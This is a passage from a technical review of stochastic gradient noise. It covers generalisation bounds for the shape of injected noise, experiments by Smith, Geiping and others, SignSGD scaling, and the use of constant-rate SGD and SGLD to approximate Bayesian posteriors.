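where the loss lies between $a_1$ and $a_2$. $Q$ is the distribution of the whole training path, and $P$ is the distribution for a comparison algorithm that doesn't see one of the training examples. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If leaving out an example barely changes the path, the network can't have memorised much about that example, and the generalisation error must be small.

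Injected noise helps because it hides the effect of leaving out a training example. Leaving one out shifts the step by a random amount whose variance along eigenvector $i$ of $C$ is proportional to the eigenvalue $c_i$. If the injected noise has variance $s_i$ in that direction, the step's contribution to the divergence is proportional to $\sum_i c_i/s_i$. Enormous noise would make this contribution tiny but prevent learning, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues fix the total variance $\sum_i s_i$. Under that constraint, $\sum_i c_i/s_i$ is smallest when $s_i\propto\sqrt{c_i}$, so the best noise covariance is proportional to $C^{1/2}$.

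They conclude that the best noise is quite close to SGD's noise. The two share their eigenvectors and are strongest in the same directions, but the square root makes the best noise much less uneven. In their network, the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance was about $10^7$ times the 500th largest, so the corresponding ratio for the best noise is only about 3,000.

The same sum also gives the bound for other noise shapes. Suppose $C$ has eigenvalues 100 and 1 and the injected noise has total variance 101.

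| Injected noise | Variances | $\sum_i c_i/s_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 50.5 and 50.5 | 2.0 |
| Proportional to $C$ | 100 and 1 | 2.0 |
| Proportional to $C^{1/2}$ | 91.8 and 9.2 | 1.2 |

Noise with exactly SGD's shape does no better here than isotropic noise, whatever the eigenvalues, as long as none is zero. The theorem therefore supports noise with a shape between the two. When the comparison algorithm was fixed to use isotropic noise, as in earlier work, the best covariance again had the eigenvectors of $C$ but less uneven eigenvalues.

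The bound is also only an upper limit, so lowering it doesn't guarantee a lower error. The actual error may be far below the bound for every noise shape. The bound assumes a bounded loss, which cross-entropy is not, and an approximate choice of the comparison algorithm. The theorem concerns noise added on top of the minibatch noise, so it doesn't cover SGD itself.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on a four-layer network with 11,330 parameters and 10,000 FashionMNIST images. With equal total variance, square-root noise and isotropic noise gave almost the same training loss, but square-root noise gave a smaller generalisation error, which was closer to SGD's. They also compared two ways of matching the strength of isotropic noise to that of noise with the gradient covariance. Matching the trace of the covariance gave the same training curve, while matching $\mathrm{Tr}(HC)$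 gave a very different one. This supports matching the trace in the experiments above.

### The strength of the noise at a fixed number of steps

The experiments on noise shape leave open how much noise is useful. Hoffer and colleagues had argued that large batches do worse because they take fewer steps, so a fair test should fix the number of steps and tune the learning rate for each batch size. Smith, Elsen and De (2020) ran such a test in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a 16-layer Wide-ResNet, a residual network with extra channels, on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates with momentum. For each combination of batch size and learning rate, they trained 15 networks and averaged the results of the best 12.

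| Batch size | Test accuracy (%) | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.5 | 0.232 |
| 1,024 | 94.5 | 0.107 |
| 2,048 | 94.9 | 0.058 |
| 8,192 | 94.6 | 0.017 |
| 16,384 | 92.5 | 0.019 |
| 32,768 | 89.9 | 0.039 |

As the batch size grows, accuracy first rises, because larger batches give better gradients and more data in total, and then falls. With a batch of 32,768 the network fits the training data better than with 2,048 but is 5 points worse on the test data, so the drop here is not caused by a failure to minimise the training loss. Training with a batch of 16,384 for 9,765 steps goes through the data about 3,200 times, which might have caused overfitting, but Smith, Elsen and De checked shorter runs at that batch size and found no improvement.

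They attribute the drop to curvature, which limits the learning rate and so keeps $\eta/B$ below its best value for very large batches. When training was fixed at 200 epochs without momentum, the best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size up to about 512 and then stopped rising. Test accuracy was constant up to that batch size and fell beyond it.

Another experiment kept the batch size at 64 and varied training from 50 to 6,400 epochs. As training lengthened, the learning rate with the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, while the one with the best test accuracy fell only by a factor of 2. With the initial and final learning rates tuned separately, the best initial rate stayed the same beyond 400 epochs while the best final rate kept falling. This suggests that networks of this kind benefit from a certain amount of noise early in training, and that training for longer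 doesn't remove the need for it.

The experiments vary only the strength of the noise, and changing the learning rate also changes the step size. The researchers also tuned on the test set, so every accuracy is slightly too high, though probably by about the same amount. They caution that their conclusions hold only for their schedule and architectures, and that other schedules might perform as well without following the same pattern.

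### Matching SGD without minibatch noise

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) found such a recipe in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every step and improved the procedure until it matched a well-tuned SGD baseline. The SGD run made 117,000 updates in 300 epochs. The rows from the third onward describe full-batch runs of 3,000 updates, with one pass through the data set per update.

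| Training procedure | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SGD, batch of 128 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, SGD's settings, 300 steps | 75.42 |
| Longer training, learning rate rising slowly to 0.4 | 87.36 |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 93.85 |
| Clipping, gradient penalty, doubled learning rate | 95.54 |
| The same, with the penalty on blocks of 32 images | 95.68 |

Clipping limits the length of the gradient, here to 0.25, without changing its direction, so a single step can't move the parameters far. The penalty is $\frac{\eta}{4}\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2$, where $g$ is the gradient on a block of images. It comes from the modified loss that Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived for an epoch of SGD. The blocks never change, so the penalty involves no random sampling. Roberts had suggested in the 2018 version of the work mentioned earlier that a similar explicit penalty might allow larger batches,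 perhaps even the full data set.

Longer training and clipping account for about 18 points of the 20-point accuracy gap between plain full-batch descent and SGD. These changes mostly solve an optimisation problem, since they brought the training loss to about the same level as SGD's. This weakens many earlier comparisons, including those that used an untuned full-batch run to show how much noise matters. When Geiping and colleagues instead injected noise into the plain full-batch run, additive noise lowered accuracy to 61.4% and multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.3%.

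The penalty accounts for most of the remaining gap. It depends on the noise through a term in $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$, the total variance, so at any one point the shape of the noise does not affect it. The penalty is linked to curvature because $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$ tends to be large where the loss is steep. Adding the same penalty to SGD gave 95.81%, hardly more than SGD alone, which fits the idea that SGD already has the penalty's effect.

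These runs still used random crops and flips. A further experiment removed that randomness by enlarging the training set tenfold with fixed crops and flips. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same images. With no augmentation at all, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% after retuning. With the same settings, the full-batch method also matched or exceeded SGD on three other networks, and it came within about half a point of SGD on VGG-16 after one change to the clipping.

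The result rules out the claim that good generalisation requires random minibatches. Noise could still be the reason ordinary SGD generalises well, because the two methods could reach similar solutions in different ways. The result is also limited to CIFAR-10, and the method makes ten times as many passes through the data, which takes far too much computation for normal use.

### Training on each example once

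All of these experiments go through a small data set many times. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) studied training in which the model sees each example only once, in *Beyond Implicit Bias*. On image and language data, small batches gave no implicit-bias advantage, and their only benefit was that each gradient step needs less computation. Vyas and colleagues suggest that SGD then takes noisy steps along the path that noiseless gradient descent would follow, and they report supporting evidence from the loss and from the functions the networks compute.

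A calculation by Roberts helps explain the difference. A small step on the full training set lowers the average loss on those $N$ examples by $\eta\left(\|\nabla L\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}(C)/N\right)$, but on new examples by only $\eta\|\nabla L\|^2$. The generalisation error therefore grows by $\eta\,\mathrm{Tr}(C)/N$ per step. In single-pass training every batch is new, so its loss before the update is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, and there is no overfitting to prevent.

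Noise still moves the parameters when a model trains on unlimited fresh data, and the theory of drift doesn't require data to be reused. But a preference among solutions matters less in this setting, because the training loss is the test loss and all points on the valley floor are equally good.

Language models see most of their pretraining text once or a few times, so the experiments on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence that noise improves the generalisation of a pretrained language model. Noise could still help in other ways, for example by interacting with the optimiser. It may also matter more when developers fine-tune the model on a small data set for several epochs.

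### Sign-based and adaptive optimisers

Developers mostly train language models with Adam or similar methods, which rescale the gradient for each weight. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler relative, SignSGD, which moves every weight up or down by the same amount $\eta$, depending on the sign of its minibatch gradient. In this analysis, the shape of the noise determines how quickly the model learns, even when every example is new.

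For a weight with average gradient $\mu$ and single-example noise of standard deviation $a$, the average sign is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sign}]\approx\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\frac{\sqrt B}{a}\;\mu$$

when the noise is much larger than the gradient. With $a=1$, $B=100$ and $\mu=0.01$, the sign is right about 54% of the time. On average SignSGD therefore behaves like SGD with each gradient divided by the size of its noise.

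If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature $h$, then $a\propto\sqrt h$, and the error along that weight shrinks at a rate proportional to $h/\sqrt h=\sqrt h$ under SignSGD, instead of $h$ under SGD. For curvatures of 1 and 0.0001, SGD learns the steep direction 10,000 times faster than the flat one, while SignSGD learns it only 100 times faster. But the random part of each SignSGD update is about equally large for every weight, and its effect on the loss takes longer to fade.

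Wang, Li and colleagues work out the consequences for a linear regression whose curvatures fall off as a power law with exponent $q$. A second exponent, $s$, is smaller for harder tasks, where more of what the model has to learn lies in flat directions. With $q=4$ and a hard task ($s=0.3$), 100 times more data reduces the error by a factor of about 4 with SGD and about 12 with SignSGD. With an easier task ($s=1$), both use the data equally well, but the largest batch that preserves this efficiency grows with the number of examples $D$ as $D^{0.2}$ for SGD and $D^{0.6}$ for SignSGD, so SignSGD needs far fewer steps.

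Wang, Li and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the advantage depends on the shape of the noise. They matched the total noise strength, tuned the learning rate for each method, and set the noise covariance proportional to $H^{\gamma}$, varying $\gamma$ from 0 (isotropic noise) to 1. SignSGD did better only when $\gamma$ was close to 1. They did not test larger values, although Zhang and colleagues had measured exponents of up to about 1.5 in classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

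The advantage also shrank when the researchers rotated the inputs so that the steep directions no longer lined up with single weights. This is the main reason to doubt that the theory applies to networks, whose steep directions usually combine many weights. Muon, an optimiser that applies a similar operation to whole weight matrices, may depend less on this alignment, but the analysis doesn't cover it.

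Wang, Li and colleagues also pretrained a language model with about 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word). They fitted the seven constants of their formula to loss curves for batches of 64 and 128, and the formula predicted the curve for a batch of 256 well, for both SignSGD and Adam. This supports the predicted dependence on batch size, but it doesn't show that the noise follows the curvature in the language model, since they didn't vary or measure the shape of the noise there. They also cite three studies from 2025 and 2026 in which Muon worked better with large batches than Adam in language-model training, and Adam better than SGD. That ordering agrees with the theory, but many other differences between the optimisers could produce it.

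## Using constant-rate SGD to approximate a Bayesian posterior

Mandt and colleagues proposed approximating the Bayesian posterior with the distribution of SGD iterates around a minimum. One runs SGD until the loss levels off, keeps the learning rate constant, and treats all later iterates as samples. This needs almost no code beyond an ordinary training loop, but it works only if their distribution has about the same spread and shape as the posterior.

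The loss $L$ must be the average negative log-posterior, including the prior term, so that the posterior is proportional to $\exp(-NL)$. If $L$ is quadratic near its minimum, the posterior there is Gaussian with covariance $H^{-1}/N$.

### The best single learning rate

Mandt and colleagues choose $\eta$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from SGD's stationary distribution $q$ to the posterior $p$. This is the average of $\ln(q/p)$ over samples from $q$. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For two Gaussians with the same mean and $D$ parameters it is

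$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\tfrac12\big[N\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)-\ln|NH\Sigma|-D\big],$$

where the bars denote a determinant. The equation for the stationary spread, $H\Sigma+\Sigma H=\frac{\eta}{B}C$, gives $\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)=\frac{\eta}{2B}\mathrm{Tr}(C)$. It also makes $\Sigma$ proportional to $\eta/B$, so $\ln|\Sigma|$ is $D\ln(\eta/B)$ plus a constant. The part of the divergence that depends on the learning rate is therefore

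$$\tfrac12\Big[\frac{N\eta}{2B}\mathrm{Tr}(C)-D\ln\frac{\eta}{B}\Big],$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\eta^*=2\,\frac BN\,\frac{D}{\mathrm{Tr}(C)}.$$

At this rate the average excess loss is $D/2N$, the same as under the posterior. The parameters can still have the wrong spread, as the regression with two inputs shows. The loss in that example corresponds to label noise of variance 1 instead of 0.25. Dividing the loss by 0.25 corrects this and multiplies $H$ by 4 and $C$ by 16, so both become $\mathrm{diag}(16,\,0.16)$. With $N=1{,}000$, $B=10$ and a flat prior, the best rate is $0.04/16.16$, or about 0.0025.

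| Distribution | Variance of the steep weight | Variance of the flat weight |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.0000625 | 0.00625 |
| SGD, best single rate | 0.000124 | 0.000124 |
| SGD, best preconditioner | 0.0000625 | 0.00625 |

With a single learning rate, SGD's variance is about twice the posterior's in the steep direction and 50 times too small in the flat one. SGD would therefore greatly underestimate the uncertainty in the flat weight.

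Constant-rate SGD misrepresents the posterior when its gradient noise covariance $C$ equals the Hessian $H$. Its stationary distribution then has variance $\eta/2B$ in every direction, while the posterior has variance $1/(Nh)$ along a direction with curvature $h$. At the best learning rate, the two variances are equal for a direction of average curvature, so SGD's variance is a thousand times too small along a direction with a thousandth of that curvature. Improving the model doesn't fix this, because $C$ equals $H$ exactly when the model is correct, as Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026) explain in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

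No single learning rate gives both weights the right variance, and the choice of divergence determines which weight gets the larger error. A variance 50 times too large in one direction adds 22.5 to $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, while one 50 times too small adds only 1.5, so the rate that minimises this divergence is low. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ instead would give a rate of 0.063. The flat weight would then have half the right variance, and the steep weight 50 times the right variance.

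Momentum doesn't help either, since it only rescales the distribution of the iterates. A momentum coefficient of 0.9 lowers the best learning rate tenfold, to 0.00025, and leaves the same mismatch. Mandt and colleagues note that different settings with the same noise scale behave differently in practice. More momentum with a smaller learning rate can make the discrete updates more stable, but too much momentum makes successive samples more similar.

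### A matrix in place of the learning rate

Suppose we replace $\eta$ by a matrix $P$, so that each update is $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-P g_t$. The equation for the spread becomes

$$PH\Sigma+\Sigma HP=\frac1B\,PCP.$$

Mandt and colleagues show that the best choice of $P$ is $P^*=\frac{2B}{N}C^{-1}$. With this choice, the right-hand side becomes $\frac2N P$, and $\Sigma=H^{-1}/N$ solves the equation. SGD then samples from the exact posterior if the assumptions hold, even when $C$ and $H$ differ. In the example, $P^*=\mathrm{diag}(0.00125,\,0.125)$ brings both variances in the table to within about 1% of the correct values. The remaining error comes from the finite step size.

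The preconditioner also speeds up sampling. With the single rate, SGD's position along the flat weight takes about 2,500 steps, or 25 passes through the data, to decorrelate. With $P^*$ it takes 50 steps along either weight.

$C$ is unknown in practice. Mandt and colleagues estimate it during the run from the difference between the gradient of one example and that of its minibatch, averaged over many steps. The full matrix has $D^2$ entries, too many for large models, so they also consider a diagonal preconditioner with entries $2B/(NC_{kk})$. In the regression, this equals $P^*$ because $C$ is diagonal. But if we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, both diagonal entries of $C$ become 8.08, and the diagonal preconditioner reduces to the best single rate, with the same errors as before. Steep directions in networks usually combine many weights, so this is probably a serious limitation.

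The proof that this diagonal choice is optimal also has a gap. It assumes that $\Sigma P^{-1}$ does not depend on $P$, which is true when $C$ is proportional to $H$ but not in general. The full-matrix result still holds because one can check it by substitution.

AdaGrad and RMSProp, the precursors of Adam, divide each weight's step by roughly the square root of the variance of its gradient noise. Mandt and colleagues derive the best overall rate for this case too. In the unrotated regression, this rate gives a variance 1.8 times too large in the steep direction and 5.5 times too small in the flat one, which is clearly better than using a single rate for all weights but still far from correct.

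### Averages as samples

Averaging the iterates can also correct the shape of the cloud, and it needs no matrix. Mandt and colleagues assume that the model is correct, so that $C=H$ and the cloud is round. They take the average of $T$ successive iterates as one sample, the average of the next $T$ as another, and so on. In a steep direction SGD forgets its position quickly, so the window contains many nearly independent values and their average varies little. In a flat direction all the values in the window are similar, and averaging hardly reduces their variance. The number of independent values is about $T\eta h/2$, so the variance of the average is

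$$\frac{\eta}{2B}\cdot\frac{2}{T\eta h}=\frac{1}{BTh}.$$

If the window is one pass through the data, $T=N/B$, this is $1/(Nh)$, the posterior variance.

This works only if the window is long compared with SGD's memory in the flattest direction. Otherwise the variance is too small by the factor

$$1-\frac{1-e^{-x}}{x},\qquad x=\frac{\eta Nh}{B}.$$

In the regression with $\eta=0.05$, this factor is 0.99 for the steep weight and 0.31 for the flat one. A much larger learning rate would make the steep direction unstable. With 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, the flat weight's factor would rise to 0.99. As Mandt and colleagues say, the method needs $N/B$ to be much larger than the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature.

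They concluded that, under optimistic conditions, averaging produces one true posterior sample per pass. Negrea, Yang and colleagues call this an error in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics* (2022). In their analysis, the learning rate shrinks in proportion to $B/N$ as the dataset grows, which keeps the spread of SGD's iterates at the scale of the posterior. Then $x$ doesn't depend on $N$ and the correction never disappears, so one has to average over many passes and rescale the result. In a simulation with Gaussian data, averages over eight passes had close to the predicted covariance, while averages over one pass did not.

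The two sides are partly describing different cases. Mandt and colleagues derived the correction themselves, and it does vanish if $\eta$ stays fixed while $N$ grows. But SGD then moves over a region much wider than the posterior, and the loss has to be quadratic over all of it.

Mandt and colleagues also argued that no sampler based on minibatch gradients can produce more than one independent sample per pass through the data. If one could, averaging many of its samples would locate the minimum more accurately than averaging SGD's iterates does for the same number of gradients. Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky proved in 1992 that no method using only noisy gradients can do this. Methods that use more information about the source of the noise, such as those that correct each minibatch with stored gradients, can exceed this limit.

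Preconditioned SGD reaches this limit in the regression. Its memory is 50 steps, and one pass of 100 steps gives the equivalent of one independent sample. However, the limit only holds if the model is correct. If we don't divide the loss by 0.25, the model assumes too much label noise, $C$ is a quarter of $H$, and preconditioned SGD produces four independent samples per pass. These samples come from a posterior with four times too much variance, which is easier to sample, although Mandt and colleagues saw little reason to expect that problems violating their assumptions would be easier.

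### The experiments

Mandt and colleagues tested constant-rate SGD on three data sets, with between 3 and 11 input features. They used linear regression for the ratings of 4,898 wines and for 45,730 measurements of protein structure, and logistic regression to detect skin in 245,057 image samples. The table shows the KL divergence between the iterates and a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. For comparison, it includes SGLD, a sampler that adds noise to minibatch gradients, and black-box variational inference, which fits the parameters of a simple distribution directly.

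| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, single rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| SGLD | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |
| Black-box variational inference | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

The full preconditioner did far better than the diagonal one, which did worse than a single learning rate on the skin data. A truly optimal diagonal preconditioner couldn't do worse, because a single rate is a special case of a diagonal preconditioner. The gap in the proof or errors in the estimate of $C$ may explain the result.

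Mandt and colleagues concluded that the preconditioner matters more than the added noise in Langevin-type samplers. The table supports this only in part, since SGLD had no preconditioner and still beat diagonal SGD by a factor of 150 on the protein data. SGLD adds isotropic noise, the kind that gives the posterior's shape.

Some entries are also puzzlingly large. In the direction that the theory minimises, the divergence at the best rate grows only with the logarithm of the mismatch, so it could hardly reach 1,000 for a model with 8 features. Either SGD departed far from the theory on the protein data, or the table reports the divergence in the opposite direction, which heavily penalises a distribution of iterates that is too narrow.

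To test averaging, they generated 10,000 examples from a linear model with ten inputs of equal variance, used a batch of 10 and averaged over one pass through the data. From random starting points, averaging estimated the posterior covariance better than SGLD or NUTS, a standard sampler that uses the full gradient. When they started at the posterior's peak, averaging converged fastest but slightly misjudged the smallest variance. Because the inputs have equal variance, the curvature is about the same in all directions, so the experiment doesn't test the method's main difficulty, which is curvature that differs between directions.

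Constant-rate SGD can also learn from the data how strong a classifier's Gaussian prior on its weights should be, which doesn't require accurate samples. Maximising over the weights and the strength together fails, because the optimum has zero weights and an infinitely strong prior. Mandt and colleagues instead updated the weights at the rate $\eta^*$ and the strength at a slowly decreasing rate, so the strength responded to the distribution of weights rather than to a single setting of them. On handwritten digits and a forest-cover data set of 500,000 examples, the strength chosen this way, without cross-validation, gave about the same validation loss as the one chosen by variational inference.

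### Later theory of tuning

Mandt and colleagues argued informally that SGD behaves like an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Negrea and colleagues proved that its whole path converges to such a process as the data set grows and the learning rate shrinks accordingly. Their theorem doesn't require a convex loss, a correct model, or batches large enough to make each gradient's noise Gaussian. Large batches aren't needed because the distribution of the iterates depends on the sum of many small steps. However, the theorem assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, which doesn't fit most neural networks.

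They used the theorem to tabulate settings for different targets. If the preconditioner is $\frac{2B}{N}H^{-1}$ instead of $\frac{2B}{N}C^{-1}$, the stationary covariance is

$$\Sigma=\frac1N\,H^{-1}CH^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance. It describes how much the best-fitting parameters would vary if we collected new data, and it remains valid when the model is wrong. In the regression with the undivided loss, the posterior variance for the steep weight is 0.00025, four times too large, because the model assumes the wrong noise variance. The sandwich gives the correct value, 0.0000625, so SGD can give better uncertainty estimates than the posterior it was meant to approximate.

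Negrea and colleagues tested the predicted sampling speeds on flight-delay records. In a logistic regression on a million observations, preconditioned SGD needed about 1.2 passes over the data per independent sample, against a prediction of 1. SGD without a preconditioner needed 150, against a prediction of 480. They also ran a Poisson regression with 25 parameters and 150,000 observations, a model chosen to fit the data badly. There, preconditioned SGD needed 1.5 passes, and SGD without a preconditioner diverged.

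Limits of this kind don't establish how much data is enough. Wang, Kasprzak and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Error Bounds for Scaling Limits of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, bound the error for a finite data set. For a fixed number of passes through the data, the bound shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{B\ln(N/B)/N}$, so it is smallest with a batch of one. The bound covers only models with one parameter, because with several parameters the order of the updates matters in a way the proof can't handle. It also grows as about the sixth power of the number of passes, so going from one pass to ten can raise it by a factor of several hundred thousand. Wang and colleagues suspect the true growth is closer to linear.

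Seo (2026), in *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD*, allows any number of parameters. The error of the Gaussian approximation, relative to the width of the cloud of iterates, is at most a constant times $\sqrt\eta$, so quartering the learning rate $\eta$ halves the bound. The result requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, noise that doesn't depend on the parameters, and noise in every direction.

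### Where the approximation breaks down

All these results assume that the loss is a single quadratic bowl in the region SGD visits. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, a set of teaching notes, tests this on 200 points from a mixture of two overlapping Gaussians, a model whose Hessian is nearly degenerate. SGD's average position was well away from the minimum, and the cloud of iterates was oriented differently than predicted. The notes also report predicted variances about ten times too large, but their formula omits the learning rate of 0.1, and including it removes most of the discrepancy. Although the formula failed here, SGD's average was close to the posterior mean.

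For neural networks, the requirement that $C$ have full rank is a more basic obstacle. The preconditioner contains $C^{-1}$, which exists only if the gradients vary in every direction. In a one-output model, each training example contributes one gradient vector, and these vectors sum to zero at a minimum, so the rank of $C$ is at most $N-1$. For a network with 9.75 million parameters and 25,000 training images, like the VGG-11 that Zhu and colleagues trained on house numbers, even ten outputs would leave more than 97% of directions without noise. The data don't constrain the parameters in those directions, so the posterior is as wide as the prior. But because SGD has no noise there, the prior's gradient, which is the same for every example, draws the parameters to a single point with zero variance.

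The preconditioned updates can also diverge when the noise is very weak. When $C$ is proportional to $H$, they are stable only if the ratio of noise to curvature exceeds $B/N$. In the earlier two-class calculation, this ratio is about $q$, the probability the model gives to the wrong class. With 50,000 examples and a batch size of 128, SGD with the exact preconditioner would therefore diverge once $q$ fell below about 0.26%, as it often does in a network that has fitted its labels.

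If we know which directions the data leave undetermined, we can treat them separately. To recover an unknown function from indirect measurements, *Stochastic gradient descent based variational inference for infinite-dimensional inverse problems* (2025) runs SGD on the components that the data inform and draws the others directly from the prior. In a neural network, the undetermined directions change from point to point in parameter space. Mandt and colleagues instead suggest adding a little isotropic noise to the gradients. This makes the noise covariance full rank, but the exact correction for the VGG-11 network would still need a matrix with about $10^{14}$ entries.

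## Langevin samplers and the bias from minibatch noise

Constant-rate SGD underestimates uncertainty in flat directions, where minibatch noise is weak. Langevin samplers solve this problem by adding Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. But they still use minibatch gradients, whose noise adds to the injected noise and spreads the parameters too widely in steep directions. Most samplers that followed SGLD differ from it mainly in how they handle this extra noise.

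### The SGLD update

With step size $\varepsilon$, SGLD changes the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,N g_t+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\xi_t,\qquad \xi_t\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $g_t$ is the minibatch gradient of the average negative log-posterior $L$. This is the Langevin update with learning rate $\eta=\varepsilon N/2$ and temperature $1/N$. An exact sampler would also put each proposed step through the Metropolis–Hastings test, which sometimes rejects a step to correct the error from finite steps. The test needs the whole data set, so Welling and Teh leave it out, on the grounds that rejections become ever rarer as the steps shrink.

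Each step injects noise of variance $\varepsilon$ in every direction. Along a direction in which the single-example gradients have variance $c$, the minibatch adds noise of variance $\varepsilon^2N^2c/4B$. The ratio of the minibatch variance to the injected variance is therefore $\varepsilon N^2c/4B$, which goes to zero with $\varepsilon$. Welling and Teh call the largest value of this ratio over all directions $\alpha$, and advise collecting samples only once $\alpha$ is well below 1.

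Reducing the step size $\varepsilon$ slows sampling. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the sampler's position takes about $2/(\varepsilon Nh)$ steps to decorrelate, so a step ten times smaller needs ten times as many gradients for each independent sample. Welling and Teh shrink $\varepsilon$ slowly enough that the step sizes sum to infinity, since otherwise the sampler could stall before crossing the posterior. They also weight each sample by its step size, because successive late samples are nearly identical. Yee Whye Teh, Alexandre Thiery and Sebastian Vollmer showed in 2016 that, even with the best schedule, halving the error of an average takes eight times as many steps, compared with four times as many for an ordinary sampler.

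Welling and Teh estimated that a sampler near the threshold needs roughly one pass through the data to traverse the posterior. This is right for the narrowest direction. The widest direction takes longer by the ratio of the two directions' variances, which is 100 in the regression with two inputs.

### The excess variance at a fixed step size

In practice, people usually stop shrinking the steps at some point, so it matters what SGLD samples from at a fixed $\varepsilon$. Assume again that the loss is quadratic and $C$ is constant. In one step, the gradient changes the covariance of the parameters by $-\frac{\varepsilon N}{2}(H\Sigma+\Sigma H)$, and the noise adds $\varepsilon I+\frac{\varepsilon^2N^2}{4B}C$. In the stationary distribution these cancel, and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives

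$$\frac N2\,(H\Sigma+\Sigma H)=I+\frac{\varepsilon N^2}{4B}\,C.$$

Mandt and colleagues print this equation with $\varepsilon N/2B$ in front of $C$, which doesn't follow from their update. The update multiplies the gradient by $\varepsilon N/2$, and squaring that factor gives the $N^2$ and the 4. In the example below, their constant would put the excess variance of the steep weight at 0.8% instead of the correct 400%.

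Since the equation is linear in $\Sigma$, its solution is a sum,

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}+\Sigma_{\text{SGD}},$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{SGD}}$ is the covariance that SGD would have at learning rate $\varepsilon N/2$ without any injected noise. SGLD's cloud is the posterior plus SGD's own cloud, so it is always too wide.

In the same regression, with $N=1{,}000$, $B=10$, $H=C=\mathrm{diag}(16,\,0.16)$ and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, SGD at the corresponding learning rate of 0.005 has a variance of 0.00025 along both weights. Adding this to the posterior variances of 0.0000625 and 0.00625 gives five times the posterior variance along the steep weight, but only 4% too much along the flat one. The table shows the effect of smaller steps.

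| $\varepsilon$ | $\alpha$ | Steep variance ÷ posterior | Flat variance ÷ posterior | Passes to forget the flat weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4 | 5.0 | 1.04 | 12.5 |
| 0.000001 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.004 | 125 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.0004 | 1,250 |

The steep variance is $1+\alpha$ times the posterior's, so Welling and Teh's threshold also measures the bias. The finite step size adds another 4% to the steep variance in the first row and much less in the rows below. Getting the steep variance to within 4% of the posterior's makes the flat weight a hundred times slower to sample. The bias also raises the loss. At $\varepsilon=0.00001$, the average excess loss is three times its value under the posterior, almost entirely because of the steep weight.

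### Rare, large errors

Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, bound the distance between SGLD's distribution and the posterior, which the covariance alone doesn't determine. They use the Wasserstein distance of order two, the smallest root-mean-square distance that samples must move to turn one distribution into the other. They assume that the loss curves upwards everywhere and let the noise vary smoothly with the parameters.

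If the fourth moment of the gradient error is finite, the distance is at most proportional to the step size $\varepsilon$. If only the variance is finite, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so halving it requires dividing the step size by four rather than two.

To show that the weaker rate isn't a flaw in the proof, Paulin and Whalley construct a noise distribution with spikes. The posterior is a standard Gaussian in one parameter. The gradient error is usually zero, but with a small probability $p$ it is $\pm\sigma/\sqrt p$. Its variance is $\sigma^2$ for every $p$, so the variance of the samples doesn't depend on $p$. With $\sigma=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, Gaussian errors move SGLD's distribution by about 0.01 from that of Langevin dynamics with exact gradients. As the spikes become rarer and larger, the distance rises to 0.14. Nearly all the samples are then where they would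 be with exact gradients, and the excess variance comes from a few very distant ones.

Real minibatch noise is bounded, so it can't reach this limit. But a data set with a single extreme example would behave somewhat like this, because that example enters a minibatch only about once per pass. The covariance formula would then predict the typical error poorly.

### Subtracting, preconditioning and evening out

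Yi-An Ma, Tianqi Chen and Emily Fox gave a general form for these samplers in *A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2015). Writing $U=NL$ for the negative log-posterior, any diffusion that has the posterior as its stationary distribution takes, under mild conditions, the form

$$d\theta=-(D+Q)\,\nabla U\,dt+\Gamma\,dt+\sqrt{2D}\;dW.$$

The matrix $D$ sets the strength of the noise and must also multiply the gradient. The matrix $Q$ is antisymmetric and produces circulating currents, which don't change the stationary distribution. The vector $\Gamma$ corrects for any change of $D$ and $Q$ with position. For example, suppose the posterior is flat but the noise variance is twice as large on the left as on the right. Without $\Gamma$, the sampler would spend twice as much time on the right, because it leaves noisy regions faster.

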